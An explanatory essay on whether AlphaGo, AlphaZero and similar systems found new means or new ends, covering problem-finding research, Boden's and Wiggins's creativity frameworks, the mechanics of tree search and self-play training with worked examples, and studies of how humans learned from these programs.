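# Novelty of means and novelty of ends in AlphaZero, AlphaFold and similar systems

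## What it means for a machine's means or its ends to be new

DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, built AlphaGo and AlphaZero to play board games and AlphaFold to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. All three programs produced things that human experts had missed. But people chose the games and the scientific problem and decided how to score success. It is therefore unclear how much we can learn from these achievements about a different ability, noticing which problems deserve attention.

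In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go. The professional player Fan Hui said in the Barbican Centre's *The story of AlphaGo* that "no experienced human player would ever have played" its 37th move in the second game. AlphaGo calculated that a human player had about a one in ten thousand chance of choosing that move. But it could only choose among Go moves, and had no way to evaluate whether Go was worth playing.

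### Means, ends and objectives

A program's means are the strategies, moves, methods or answers it uses to reach a given aim. Its ends are the aims themselves, including the choice of which problems are worth solving. AlphaGo's 37th move, for example, was a new means to the existing end of winning at Go.

Whether something is an end or a means depends on whose activity is being described. Winning was AlphaGo's end in playing Go, but it was a means for DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, the company's co-founder, told the Barbican Centre that DeepMind used games to evaluate its systems and hoped to apply them later to society's larger problems. Anyone who claims that a machine has found a new end therefore has to say whether it is new for the machine, for its makers or for everybody.

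Engineers usually set a learning program's end as an objective, a quantity that training pushes the program to maximize or minimize, such as games won or prediction error. During training, the program may also form a learned evaluation, an estimate of how good a situation is for that objective. AlphaGo's learned evaluation was its value network, which predicted the winner. Even if a learned evaluation contradicts what every expert believes about a position, it is still an estimate of who will win, so its novelty appears to be one of means.

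Programs also inherit human views about what is important, through the choice of problem, data or objective. We can call this inherited salience. AlphaGo first trained on thousands of expert games, which carried human opinions about good moves into the program. Training without human games would remove those opinions, but not the earlier human judgment that Go was a problem worth working on with computers.

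### Three kinds of new end

Suppose a hospital has a program whose objective is to reduce deaths from infection. The program could acquire a new objective if somebody, or the program itself, replaced deaths with cost per patient as the number to reduce. It could instead take up a new problem under the old objective. For example, while everyone is asking which antibiotic works best, the program might report that deaths cluster around one ward's water supply, which nobody had thought to test. The remaining possibility is a new view of what matters. The program's reports might begin to give weight to patients who survive an infection but stay ill for years. This changes which questions are most worth asking, whether or not anyone writes the change into the objective.

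The question of whether AI can notice neglected problems is mainly about new problems and new views of what matters. If someone picks a measurable quantity at random and tells a program to maximize it, the program has a new objective, but neither the person nor the program has noticed a problem. A new objective is also not required, since the discovery about the water supply leaves the objective exactly as people wrote it. So the fact that people set the objective does not by itself show that a machine cannot notice neglected problems. An objective such as "reduce deaths from infection" leaves plenty of room for finding problems, while "win this game of Go" leaves very little.

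The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley gives a reason to doubt that even a broad objective leaves this much room. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) reports his argument that ambitious goals are deceptive because the stepping stones towards them often look unrelated to the goal. A search that scores every step by its progress towards the goal will therefore discard them. The paper's example is YouTube, which started as a video dating site. If Stanley is right, a system with a fixed objective will tend to miss the odd-looking problems that later turn out to matter, though it could still find some.

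### Presented and discovered problems

Psychologists use the term "problem finding" for the ability to notice or formulate a problem worth solving, as opposed to solving one that somebody has already posed. Csikszentmihalyi (2014), in *The Systems Model of Creativity*, reprints a 1971 paper in which he and Jacob Getzels placed problems on a scale according to how much of the problem is clear at the start, how much of the method is already known, and how far people agree on what a good solution would be. At one end are presented problems, where the solver knows all of this and only has to follow the right steps. At the other are discovered problems, where somebody must first identify the problem, and nobody yet knows the method or what a good answer would look like. Go, as DeepMind took it up, sits some way from both ends, because the problem and the test of success were clear from the start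 but nobody had the method.

*Problem Construction and Creativity* (Reiter-Palmon et al., 1997) quotes Getzels's example of two cars that each blow a tyre on the same deserted road. Neither has a jack. The people in the first car ask where they can get a jack, and start walking to a service station several miles back. The people in the second ask how they can raise the car. They see a barn with a pulley for lifting hay, use it to hoist the car, change the tyre and drive off. Both groups have the same objective, but the second succeeds because it poses a better problem.

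Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi also tested whether this kind of behavior affects the result. They gave 31 advanced students at a leading art school a table with 27 objects on it. Each student arranged some of the objects on a second table and drew them while an observer took notes and photographs. According to Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, about half the students settled quickly on an arrangement and spent their time developing it. The other half turned objects over, changed the arrangement, erased and started again. Five artists and critics then rated the drawings without knowing who had made them. They found the drawings more original when the students had explored more while formulating the problem. There was no such relationship with craftsmanship.

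Sawyer adds that of the 11 students who did the least problem finding, eight had left art altogether five years after graduation. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sample was small and all male and the judges agreed only modestly, with a coefficient of agreement on originality of 0.31 for individual ratings and 0.69 for the five combined. But later work has found similar results. Reiter-Palmon and colleagues gave 195 undergraduates six everyday problems and found that those who were better at restating problems also produced better and more original solutions. They also cite a study by Smilansky in which intelligence did not account for people's differences in constructing problems. If a machine can be good at solving problems without being good at finding them, as seems to be true of people, then great strength at solving is weak evidence of any strength at finding.

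The literature has many names for these skills, and *The Creative Problem Finding Hierarchy* (2019) sorts them into five processes. In *Problem Finding and Problem Invention*, Root Bernstein uses "problem finding" only for picking out the most important and tractable problems among many, and "problem invention" for seeing such problems where others do not. The distinction matters particularly for neglected problems, because some are widely known and others have not been noticed. In its broader sense, "problem finding" covers both skills.

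Mark Runco, a creativity theorist, cites the absence of problem finding as a reason not to call AI creative. According to Budd and Scarfe's summary of his 2023 essays, he also argued that AI systems lack intrinsic motivation and autonomy, and called their output "pseudo-creativity". These objections are separate, since a program with no motives of its own could still point to a problem that everybody had overlooked.

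### Exploring a space and changing it

In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden called an idea or artifact creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. She distinguished three kinds of creativity. The first combines familiar things in unfamiliar ways, as in the comparison of an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities inside a conceptual space, her term for a structured style of thought that a social group shares, such as the sonnet or the game of chess. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can think things they could not think before.

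In *Three Types of Creativity*, Marcus du Sautoy's mathematical example of transformation is the square root of minus one, which mathematicians arrived at by dropping the assumption that every square is positive. He also reports Boden's belief that exploration accounts for 97 percent of human creativity, so calling a machine's discovery exploratory hardly belittles it.

Boden's own examples suggest that her distinction between exploration and transformation is not the same as the distinction between new means and new ends. Some art programs make random changes to their own rules and produce images with no visible relation to the parent images. When she wrote, a person still had to pick the best images in each generation, because nobody could state aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to apply them. The standard of success therefore came from a person, even though the machine produced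 the transformation. In drug design, where people can often state the criteria, a program could also do the selecting, but it would use criteria that people had written down. Hassabis made a related point about Go in the Barbican Centre's piece, saying that anybody can play an original move by playing at random, but that a move is creative only if it is also effective, which in Go means that it helps to win.

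### Wiggins's three sets of rules

Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, formalizes Boden's scheme and separates several things that the word "transformation" conflates. He starts from a universe U of all possible concepts of any kind, such as poems, theorems or games, and then uses three sets of rules, each with a different function.

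The rules R define the conceptual space. They give every concept a score between 0 and 1, and a concept belongs to the space C if it scores at least 0.5. In simplified notation:

C = {c in U : R(c) ≥ 0.5}

The rules T are a search strategy. They take a list of concepts already under consideration and produce the next list. Starting from an empty concept and repeating the step any number of times gives the set of everything the strategy can reach. The rules E are for evaluation, and score how good a concept is. What the system finds of value is then:

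Finds = {c reachable by T : E(c) ≥ 0.5}

Members of a community share R, but each has their own T. An expert organist and a struggling student may both harmonize a tune under the rules of Bach's style, using very different techniques. A particular T may therefore be unable to reach some concepts in C. AlphaGo's 37th move is nearly an example, because it was legal but the way professionals choose moves almost never led to it.

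Boden's transformation corresponds to a change in R. Wiggins discusses one of her favorite cases, Kekulé's discovery that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. The discovery changed R, since chemists had allowed only chains. E did not change, because chemists still judged a proposed structure by whether it explained the chemical data. A standard example of transformational creativity was therefore a new means to an existing end.

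A new end in the fullest sense would involve a change in E. Wiggins asks how new ideas can lead to changes in evaluation but leaves the question to future work. He does show that transformation is exploration one level up, a search through sets of rules. But for him, a good new set of rules must at least admit some new concept that the old E values, so transformation is still judged by the existing ends.

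Ritchie's *A closer look at creativity as search* (2012) repaired the framework so that the higher-level search runs over whole systems, including their standards of value. But that search needs its own standard for ranking the systems, so one can ask again where the standard came from. Alan Bundy, commenting on Boden's essay for the National Humanities Center, pressed this point with the example of rugby. Players explore what the rules allow, while the sport's governing board explores a space of possible rules with safety and attractiveness in mind. When a computer does the board's kind of work, Bundy argued, a human programmer has already done the tough part by constructing that higher space. Philosophers have long disputed whether anyone, human or machine, can reason about ends without some further end to go by.

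### New rules, new searches and new standards in noughts and crosses

Noughts and crosses is small enough to show what each change means. In this example, the concepts are complete strategies, which are plans that give a reply to every position.

| Component | In the ordinary game | A possible change | The effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, the rules of the space | Legal strategies on a three-by-three board | A four-by-four board, with three in a row still enough to win | Strategies that had no place in the old game |
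| T, the search strategy | Try moves and remember which ones lost | Work backwards from every finished game | A surer way to find strategies in the same game |
| E, the rules of evaluation | Prefer strategies that never lose | Prefer strategies that keep a young opponent interested | Some former blunders become good moves |

A change in T is only a new means, while a change in E gives the player a new objective. A change in R is harder to classify because the classification depends on why the player made the change. Kekulé changed the rules to solve a problem that chemists already had, but somebody who moves to a larger board out of boredom has taken up a different game.

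Suppose E accepts only strategies that guarantee the first player a win. The ordinary game has none, since two careful players always draw. Wiggins calls this condition conceptual uninspiration. The space contains nothing that the evaluation rules accept, so a better search cannot help. A program that could only search would exhaust the game and stop, but one that recognized the problem and proposed the larger board, where the first player can force a win, would have found a new problem under its old objective. If it then judged that the interesting question was why some games have forced wins and others do not, and ranked games by how much they would help answer it, it would have a new view of what matters.

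### Four questions for any case

When a program surprises the experts, four questions help to separate the machine's contribution from that of the people around it.

1. Who chose the problem? This includes the decision that the problem was worth anybody's effort, which people may have made decades before the program existed.
2. Who set the score? The answer may be an engineer who wrote down an objective. It may also be a person who looks through the output and keeps the best, as with Boden's evolving images.
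3. What did the system work out for itself? Strategies and learned evaluations belong here if they were absent from the data and the instructions.
4. What would have counted as a new end? The answer has to be something the system could have done or failed to do, like proposing the larger board. Without one, a skeptic can dismiss any result as mere optimization, and an enthusiast can call any surprising move a new aim.

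## How AlphaGo and AlphaZero found moves that humans had missed

When AlphaGo played move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, it estimated from human games that there was almost no chance a person would play the move. It also estimated, by looking ahead and drawing on games it had played against itself, that the move was a good way to win. AlphaGo could find moves that people had missed because the second estimate could override the first. Its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, never used an estimate based on human games.

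### From human games to self-play

The version that beat Lee used two neural networks, which are programs whose behavior depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The policy network took a board position and gave each possible move a probability. The value network took a position and predicted who would win. According to *Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021), DeepMind first trained the policy network on 28.4 million positions from 160,000 human games, until it predicted the human player's next move correctly 56 percent of the time. This is supervised learning, in which a program learns to reproduce known answers. The network then played millions of games against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted its weights to favor moves that led to wins. DeepMind trained the value network on positions from self-play.

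*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play instead of from human games. It started with random weights, so it played at random at first, and it used a single network in place of AlphaGo's two. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero, with a separate copy of the program trained for each game.

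### How search improves on the network's first guess

For each position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is. Monte Carlo tree search then tests these estimates by running simulations, 1,600 for each move in AlphaGo Zero's training and 800 in AlphaZero's. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the evaluation to update its record of every move along the line.

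At each step, the simulation follows the move a with the highest score, where

score(a) = Q(s, a) + k × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

- Q(s, a) is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move so far. It starts at 0.
- P(s, a) is the probability the network gave the move before any search.
- N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves from that position.
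- k is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

The first part of the score favors moves that have led to good results so far in the search. The second part is a bonus for moves that the network rated highly or that the search has seldom tried. The bonus shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so the move's results count for more and the network's initial rating counts for less.

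In a match, the program plays the move with the most visits. Halina explains that a few freak results distort a visit count less than they distort an average.

### A worked example with two moves

Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B, and the network gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1. The network favors the worse move, because every simulation through A returns −0.2 and every simulation through B returns +0.4. In a real search, the results would vary as the search went deeper. Let k be 1, and let the first simulation try A.

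| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Visits to B | Score of A | Score of B | Next to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.14 | A |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.17 | A |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 | B |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.51 | B |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 0.38 | 0.42 | B |

The search tries A for the first four simulations because the network rated it higher. By then A's bonus has shrunk so much that B, still untested, has the higher score. The first simulation of B returns +0.4, and the search spends most of the remaining simulations on B. After 50 simulations B has 40 visits and A has 10, so the program plays B, which the network had ranked a distant second.

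If the network initially gives a good move a very low probability, the search can still fail to try it when the obvious alternative looks acceptable. If simulations through A returned +0.2, the search would first try B after 17 simulations. If the network had also given B a probability of only one in ten thousand, the search would need about four million simulations. AlphaGo Zero's training reduces this risk by mixing random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, which gives unlikely moves some chance of being tried.

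### How the games retrain the network

At the end of a self-play game, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with 0 for a draw in AlphaZero's version. Every position in the game becomes a training example. It comes with the result and with π, the share of visits that the search gave to each move. Training then adjusts the weights, written θ, to reduce this loss:

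l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second is a sum over all the moves, and it is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's shares. The third penalizes large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorize its training games. The constant c sets how strong this penalty is.

In the example, the search's shares are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The second term is 1.86 while the network still favours A, and would fall to 0.50 if the network's probabilities matched those shares. If the network had predicted a result of −0.1 and the player then won, the first term would be 1.21, and training would raise the prediction for that position. In similar positions later, the network will favour B from the start, and the search can spend its simulations on what comes after B. Over millions of games, these small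 corrections can add up to a style of play that was in neither the original network nor any human game.

The program plays unfamiliar moves only when they help it win, because the loss does not reward a move for being surprising or for differing from human play.

### What self-play removes and what it leaves

In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) described a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance "with no human input". The paper on the program specifies more exactly what people did and did not supply.

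AlphaGo Zero learned through self-play, without expert games or handcrafted measures of a good position, so it didn't start with human opinions about good moves. Earlier Go programs all excluded moves that filled in their own "eyes", the empty points that keep a group of stones alive, because such moves are nearly always blunders. AlphaGo Zero wasn't given this rule and had to learn through play that these moves are usually bad.

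Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that was still built into the program. It had the complete rules, including which moves are legal and when a game ends, and a method for scoring the final position. The shape of its network matched the 19-by-19 board. It also relied on the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game. AlphaZero had to drop this assumption because chess and shogi lack these symmetries. The paper describes these items as what someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game.

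People also chose how to define winning. AlphaGo Zero learned to estimate the probability of a win, and a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty. For chess and shogi, DeepMind had AlphaZero estimate the expected result instead, and scored a draw halfway between a win and a loss. If DeepMind had scored draws as losses, AlphaZero would presumably have learned to take more risks in chess, under the same rules of play.

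Researchers had settled on Go as a test of artificial intelligence before DeepMind existed, and DeepMind followed them with AlphaGo and its successors. Halina recounts that computer scientists had compared chess to the fruit fly in genetics since the 1960s, because it was convenient for studying intelligence. When programs mastered chess by searching huge numbers of positions, Go became the preferred game, because it has far more possible moves and even its best players cannot reduce their skill to explicit rules.

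### How strong the self-taught programs became

The table gives the results of 100-game matches that the two groups of researchers reported.

| Program | Self-play training | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million games in 3 days | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 100 wins, 0 losses |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million games in 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89 wins, 11 losses |
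| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games in 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million games in 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games in 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 wins, 40 losses |

AlphaGo Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and handcrafted features. It beat top professionals 60–0 online. Stockfish was a champion chess program, and Elmo was a champion shogi program. AlphaZero's short training times are a little misleading because 5,000 specialized chips generated its games in parallel.

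The match with Master does not isolate the effect of human games, because Master also kept features that people had designed. Silver and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to imitate human moves. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Even so, the two matched professionals' moves at similar rates. The imitator's first choice was the professional's move 54 percent of the time. AlphaGo Zero, which had never seen a human game, matched 49 percent of the time after three days of training, and its larger network matched 51 percent of the time after 40 days.

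Search mattered at least as much as the network's unaided choice of moves. On the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points higher should win about three games in four, the larger version of AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185. The same network playing its top-ranked move without search rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in 2015.

### What the one-in-ten-thousand figure measures

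The earlier AlphaGo, which had first learned from human games, played Move 37. One commentator thought the move was a mistake, and Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to answer it. David Silver, who led the project, later checked the program's calculations. *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016) reports that AlphaGo had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play the move.

The program used such estimates to decide which moves to examine. The figure corresponds to P in the selection rule above, not Q. It measures how unusual the move was for people, not how good it was.

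Google reported that Lee's own best move of the match, move 78 in the fourth game, which was his only win, also had a one in ten thousand chance of being played by a human. Since a human did play it, the figure can't distinguish moves that only a machine could find from those a person might occasionally find.

It is also slightly unclear which humans the figure describes. Halina says the training games came from professionals, but Silver and colleagues label them as amateur games from the online server KGS. If Silver and colleagues are right, the figure is an estimate of what strong amateurs would do. The reaction of the professionals who were watching is stronger evidence that professionals would not have played the move.

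### Overturned conventions

Go players pass on much of their knowledge as proverbs and joseki, standard corner sequences that experts consider fair to both sides. Halina gives two examples of how AlphaGo departed from them. It regularly left a joseki one or more moves before professionals thought the sequence was over, and gained by playing elsewhere. It also ignored the proverb that "the second line is the route to defeat". Players now credit it with a new joseki, the "giant crawl", a series of moves along the second line from the edge of the board.

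AlphaGo Zero learned conventional moves before it found unconventional ones. After three hours of training it played greedily to capture stones, much like a human beginner, and by 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive. It discovered several joseki that professionals use, played them often for a while, and then came to prefer previously unknown variations. Human beginners learn very early about ladders, which are chains of forced captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

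In an interview recorded in Frank Lantz's *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, a game designer, that people had expected to copy the programs' new patterns but instead learned that a player can break off any pattern at any point if the rest of the board justifies it. This lesson is broader than any single sequence, but it is still advice about how to win.

### How professionals took up the new moves

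Professional Go players began copying AlphaGo before they understood it. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) described them trying out its early "three-three invasions", moves deep into a corner that the opponent has already started to claim. The invasions had not yet clearly improved their results, perhaps because the players did not know how to follow them up.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for a lasting effect in more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They examined the first 60 moves of each game and judged their quality with KataGo, a superhuman open-source program. For each position, they compared KataGo's estimated chance of winning after the human's move with its estimate after its own preferred move, and defined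 the human move's quality as 100 percent minus the difference.

A game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before. A game that first differed from all earlier recorded games at move 10 scored 50, and one that did so at move 20 scored 40. The score tends to fall over time because each year's games use up more of the possible sequences.

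The quality of human Go moves stayed roughly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won its matches and strong programs became available. The novelty of moves jumped at the same time. Before then, novel moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, measured by the player's chance of winning. Afterwards they were still worse on average, but by only 0.09 points, because novel moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

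Shin and colleagues found evidence that the players had done more than memorize the programs' moves. The researchers removed the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and found that the rest had improved too. The players' moves also improved in positions late enough in the game to be almost certainly new to them, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's line. Memorization still plays some part. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap. According to Morse, he got through a notoriously complicated joseki in the second game because he had memorized KataGo's answers to it.

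The study does not establish what caused the improvement, but other evidence suggests it was the programs. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly while their peers did.

The programs' effect on the game as a whole is less certain. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analyzed more than 118,000 games going back to 1600 and found that AI had disrupted opening moves only modestly and briefly. The variety of openings has recently declined. This decline is compatible with the earlier result, because players can leave the old sequences sooner and still converge on the same new ones. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites evidence of such convergence, a steep rise since 2017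 in how often human moves match those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero.

In all of this, people were learning new means to an end they already had. Shin and colleagues' measure could not have detected a new end, because it scores every move by its effect on the chance of winning. If some professionals had started to care more about playing beautifully than about winning, the study would have recorded a decline in the quality of their decisions.

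### Halina's two ingredients of insight

Marta Halina, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, asks whether AlphaGo solves problems creatively by the standards that psychologists apply to animals. In one experiment, food hangs from a perch on a long string, and some ravens get it on the first trial by pulling up a length of string, standing on the slack and pulling again. Researchers who call this insight mean that the bird worked through the actions in its head before trying them.

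One of the two ingredients Halina draws from this research is mental scenario building, the ability to test actions in imagination. She argues that AlphaGo has this ability in the form of tree search, which tries out moves and discards most of them before the program plays one. The search also covers moves that never came up in training, so it does more than repeat what worked before.

The other ingredient is domain generality, an understanding that carries over from one setting to another. Halina's human example is the classic puzzle of attaching a lit candle to a wall using a book of matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to tack the box to the wall as a shelf, but most people miss it because they see the box only as a container.

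She argues that AlphaGo lacks this ingredient, as variants of Go show. Tibetan Go gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners, and in the Korean variant bangneki the loser pays a fixed wager for every ten points of the losing margin. Human players can adjust to these rules after a short explanation, but AlphaGo could not play the variants successfully. AlphaZero is general in a weaker sense, because its learning method works for several games but it needs separate training for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

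Halina nevertheless credits AlphaGo with transformational creativity, Boden's term for changing a conceptual space, on the grounds that it radically changed how people think about Go. Whether this is right depends on what the space contains. AlphaGo only explored the space if it contains every legal way of playing, but changed it if it contains just the ways that professionals took seriously. In Wiggins's terms, the second case would be a change in R, the rules that define the space, with no change in E, the standard of evaluation.

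### Would a more general program have found new problems?

Halina's examples suggest that domain generality would not have been enough for AlphaGo to find problems as well as solve them, and she does not claim that it would. In Bangneki, the size of a defeat matters, which changes what a player should aim for, but somebody has to tell the player about the new rule. A program that could switch to any variant on request would be very good at adopting ends that people gave it, but it might never propose a variant or assess whether one was worth playing.

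Finding problems doesn't always require generality, either. Morse describes an online community whose members look for positions that KataGo misjudges, so that its developers can train it on them. These people need to know little besides Go. A program could do some of this work itself, for example by searching for positions where its first guess differs from the result of a much deeper search.

AlphaGo Zero came closest to this because it generated its own training positions by playing against itself. But it sampled those positions uniformly at random from the most recent 500,000 games, rather than selecting the ones it could learn most from. The search's exploration bonus only influenced which moves it considered within a single position.

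Generality matters for problems that depend on connecting one setting with another. In Getzels's story of the two cars, the second group of travelers could ask a better question because they saw that a barn's pulley for lifting hay would also lift a car. The candle puzzle demands the same flexibility. A program that has only ever represented a Go board has no other setting to connect it with. Even with wider knowledge, it would still lack a reason to treat one of the many possible questions as more important than the others.

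In Go, White receives extra points, called komi, to compensate for moving second. The question of how large komi should be would have made a fair test. According to Morse, it started at around 3.5 points, and players gradually raised it to about 7.5 as they learned how much the first move was worth. AlphaGo Zero trained with a fixed komi, so its prediction for the empty board was in effect an estimate of whether that komi was fair. A person could have used the prediction to suggest a different komi, but the program could not, because its network had no input for komi and could output only move probabilities and a predicted result.

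If a Go program had reported that the rules favored one side and proposed a correction, it would have raised a question about fairness when its only objective was to win. That would have been a sign of a new view of what matters. Proposing a different game that people found worth playing would have been a much larger step.

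## What AlphaZero learned to value, and what Go programs failed to notice

AlphaZero learned to weigh the features of a chess position differently from people, though it never proposed a new game. In MIT Technology Review's interview *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), David Silver described a game in which AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row to Stockfish and then offered a fifth. Chess players usually count a pawn as one point and a knight or bishop as three, so four pawns are a heavy loss. Stockfish rated itself far ahead, but AlphaZero also rated its own position highly, having learned, in Silver's words, that "it's better to have the position than the four pawns".

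Silver said the two programs disagreed because Stockfish then relied on a module that rated positions by human standards, whereas AlphaZero had formed its own standards through play. AlphaZero thus seems to have escaped inherited ideas about what matters in a position, though Silver also said in the interview that a system trained this way learns "how to achieve the goals we set it". The two remarks are compatible if AlphaZero changed how chess positions are judged without changing the point of the game.

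### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

DeepMind's researchers looked for familiar chess ideas in AlphaZero before they looked for ones that were new to people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues scored positions from 100,000 human games for known concepts such as king safety. They then tested whether a linear formula could recover those scores from the numbers inside AlphaZero's network. It could for many concepts, even though AlphaZero had never trained on human games.

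The researchers also examined which concepts best predicted the network's evaluation of a position. Material (the total value of each side's pieces) and space became relevant after about 2,000 training steps. Mobility, threats and king safety gained most of their weight only after 32,000 steps. By 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces had moved close to those people use.

What AlphaZero learned about chess therefore overlapped a good deal with human knowledge, but in places the overlap shrank as the program improved. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to recover from the network and then harder again, and McGrath and colleagues left most of what they found in the later layers unexplained. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a different program of grandmaster strength,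 which encoded human concepts with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 percent in its deeper ones.

Unfamiliar representations are not necessarily insights. Lomasov and colleagues note that the program they studied drops from a 2750 rating to near amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Some of what its deeper layers encode may therefore be useful only in familiar arrangements.

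### How to extract a concept nobody has named

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, and required that another player or program could learn it and use it to solve new problems.

When the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as another list of the same length, v. To score how strongly the concept is present, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products, which gives v·z.

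To find suitable values of v, they used AlphaZero's search, which produces a preferred line of play from each position along with lines that it rejects. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it increases some feature, the feature's score should be higher there than in the rejected line at every step. This gives the problem

minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for every step t

where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from the rejected one. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in v, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero, which keeps the concept simple. In practice the inequality needs some margin, because a v made up entirely of zeros would otherwise satisfy it.

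Suppose a layer had only three numbers. The preferred line gives (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 1), while the rejected line gives (2, 3, 1) and then (4, 2, 1). The list v = (0, 1, 0) scores the preferred line at 5 and 6 and the rejected line at 3 and 2, so it could represent a reason for the choice. The list (1, 0, 0) fails at the second step, where it scores the preferred line at 3 and the rejected line at 4.

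AlphaZero might also choose a line to prevent something, in which case the inequality is reversed. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated almost equally, since its choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves, because these positions were likely to involve ideas learned late in training.

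### Tests of teachability and novelty

This procedure produces many candidate concepts, including known ideas and patterns that apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues first tested whether each concept was teachable. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

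The students learned much more from the concept's own positions than from random ones. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations by self-play. This selection stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

For novelty, the researchers ran human games and AlphaZero's games through the network and derived a set of basic directions from each. They then tried to rebuild the concept from k directions of each kind:

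novelty(v) = (error using human directions)² − (error using AlphaZero's directions)²

A positive score means that the concept can be reconstructed better from AlphaZero's games than from human games. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates passed both filters.

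The novelty test compares how people and AlphaZero play rather than what they know. A grandmaster could know an idea but never play it because they consider it bad. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the discovered concepts often combine elements that players already know. The new part was often the judgment that the combination was worth playing in a particular kind of position.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a black pawn could attack it, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The detour lured the pawn forward and weakened the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and continued to develop its pieces. White stands better after the sacrifice, but would be lost if the black pawn had not advanced.

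### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four top grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published scores are anonymous.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

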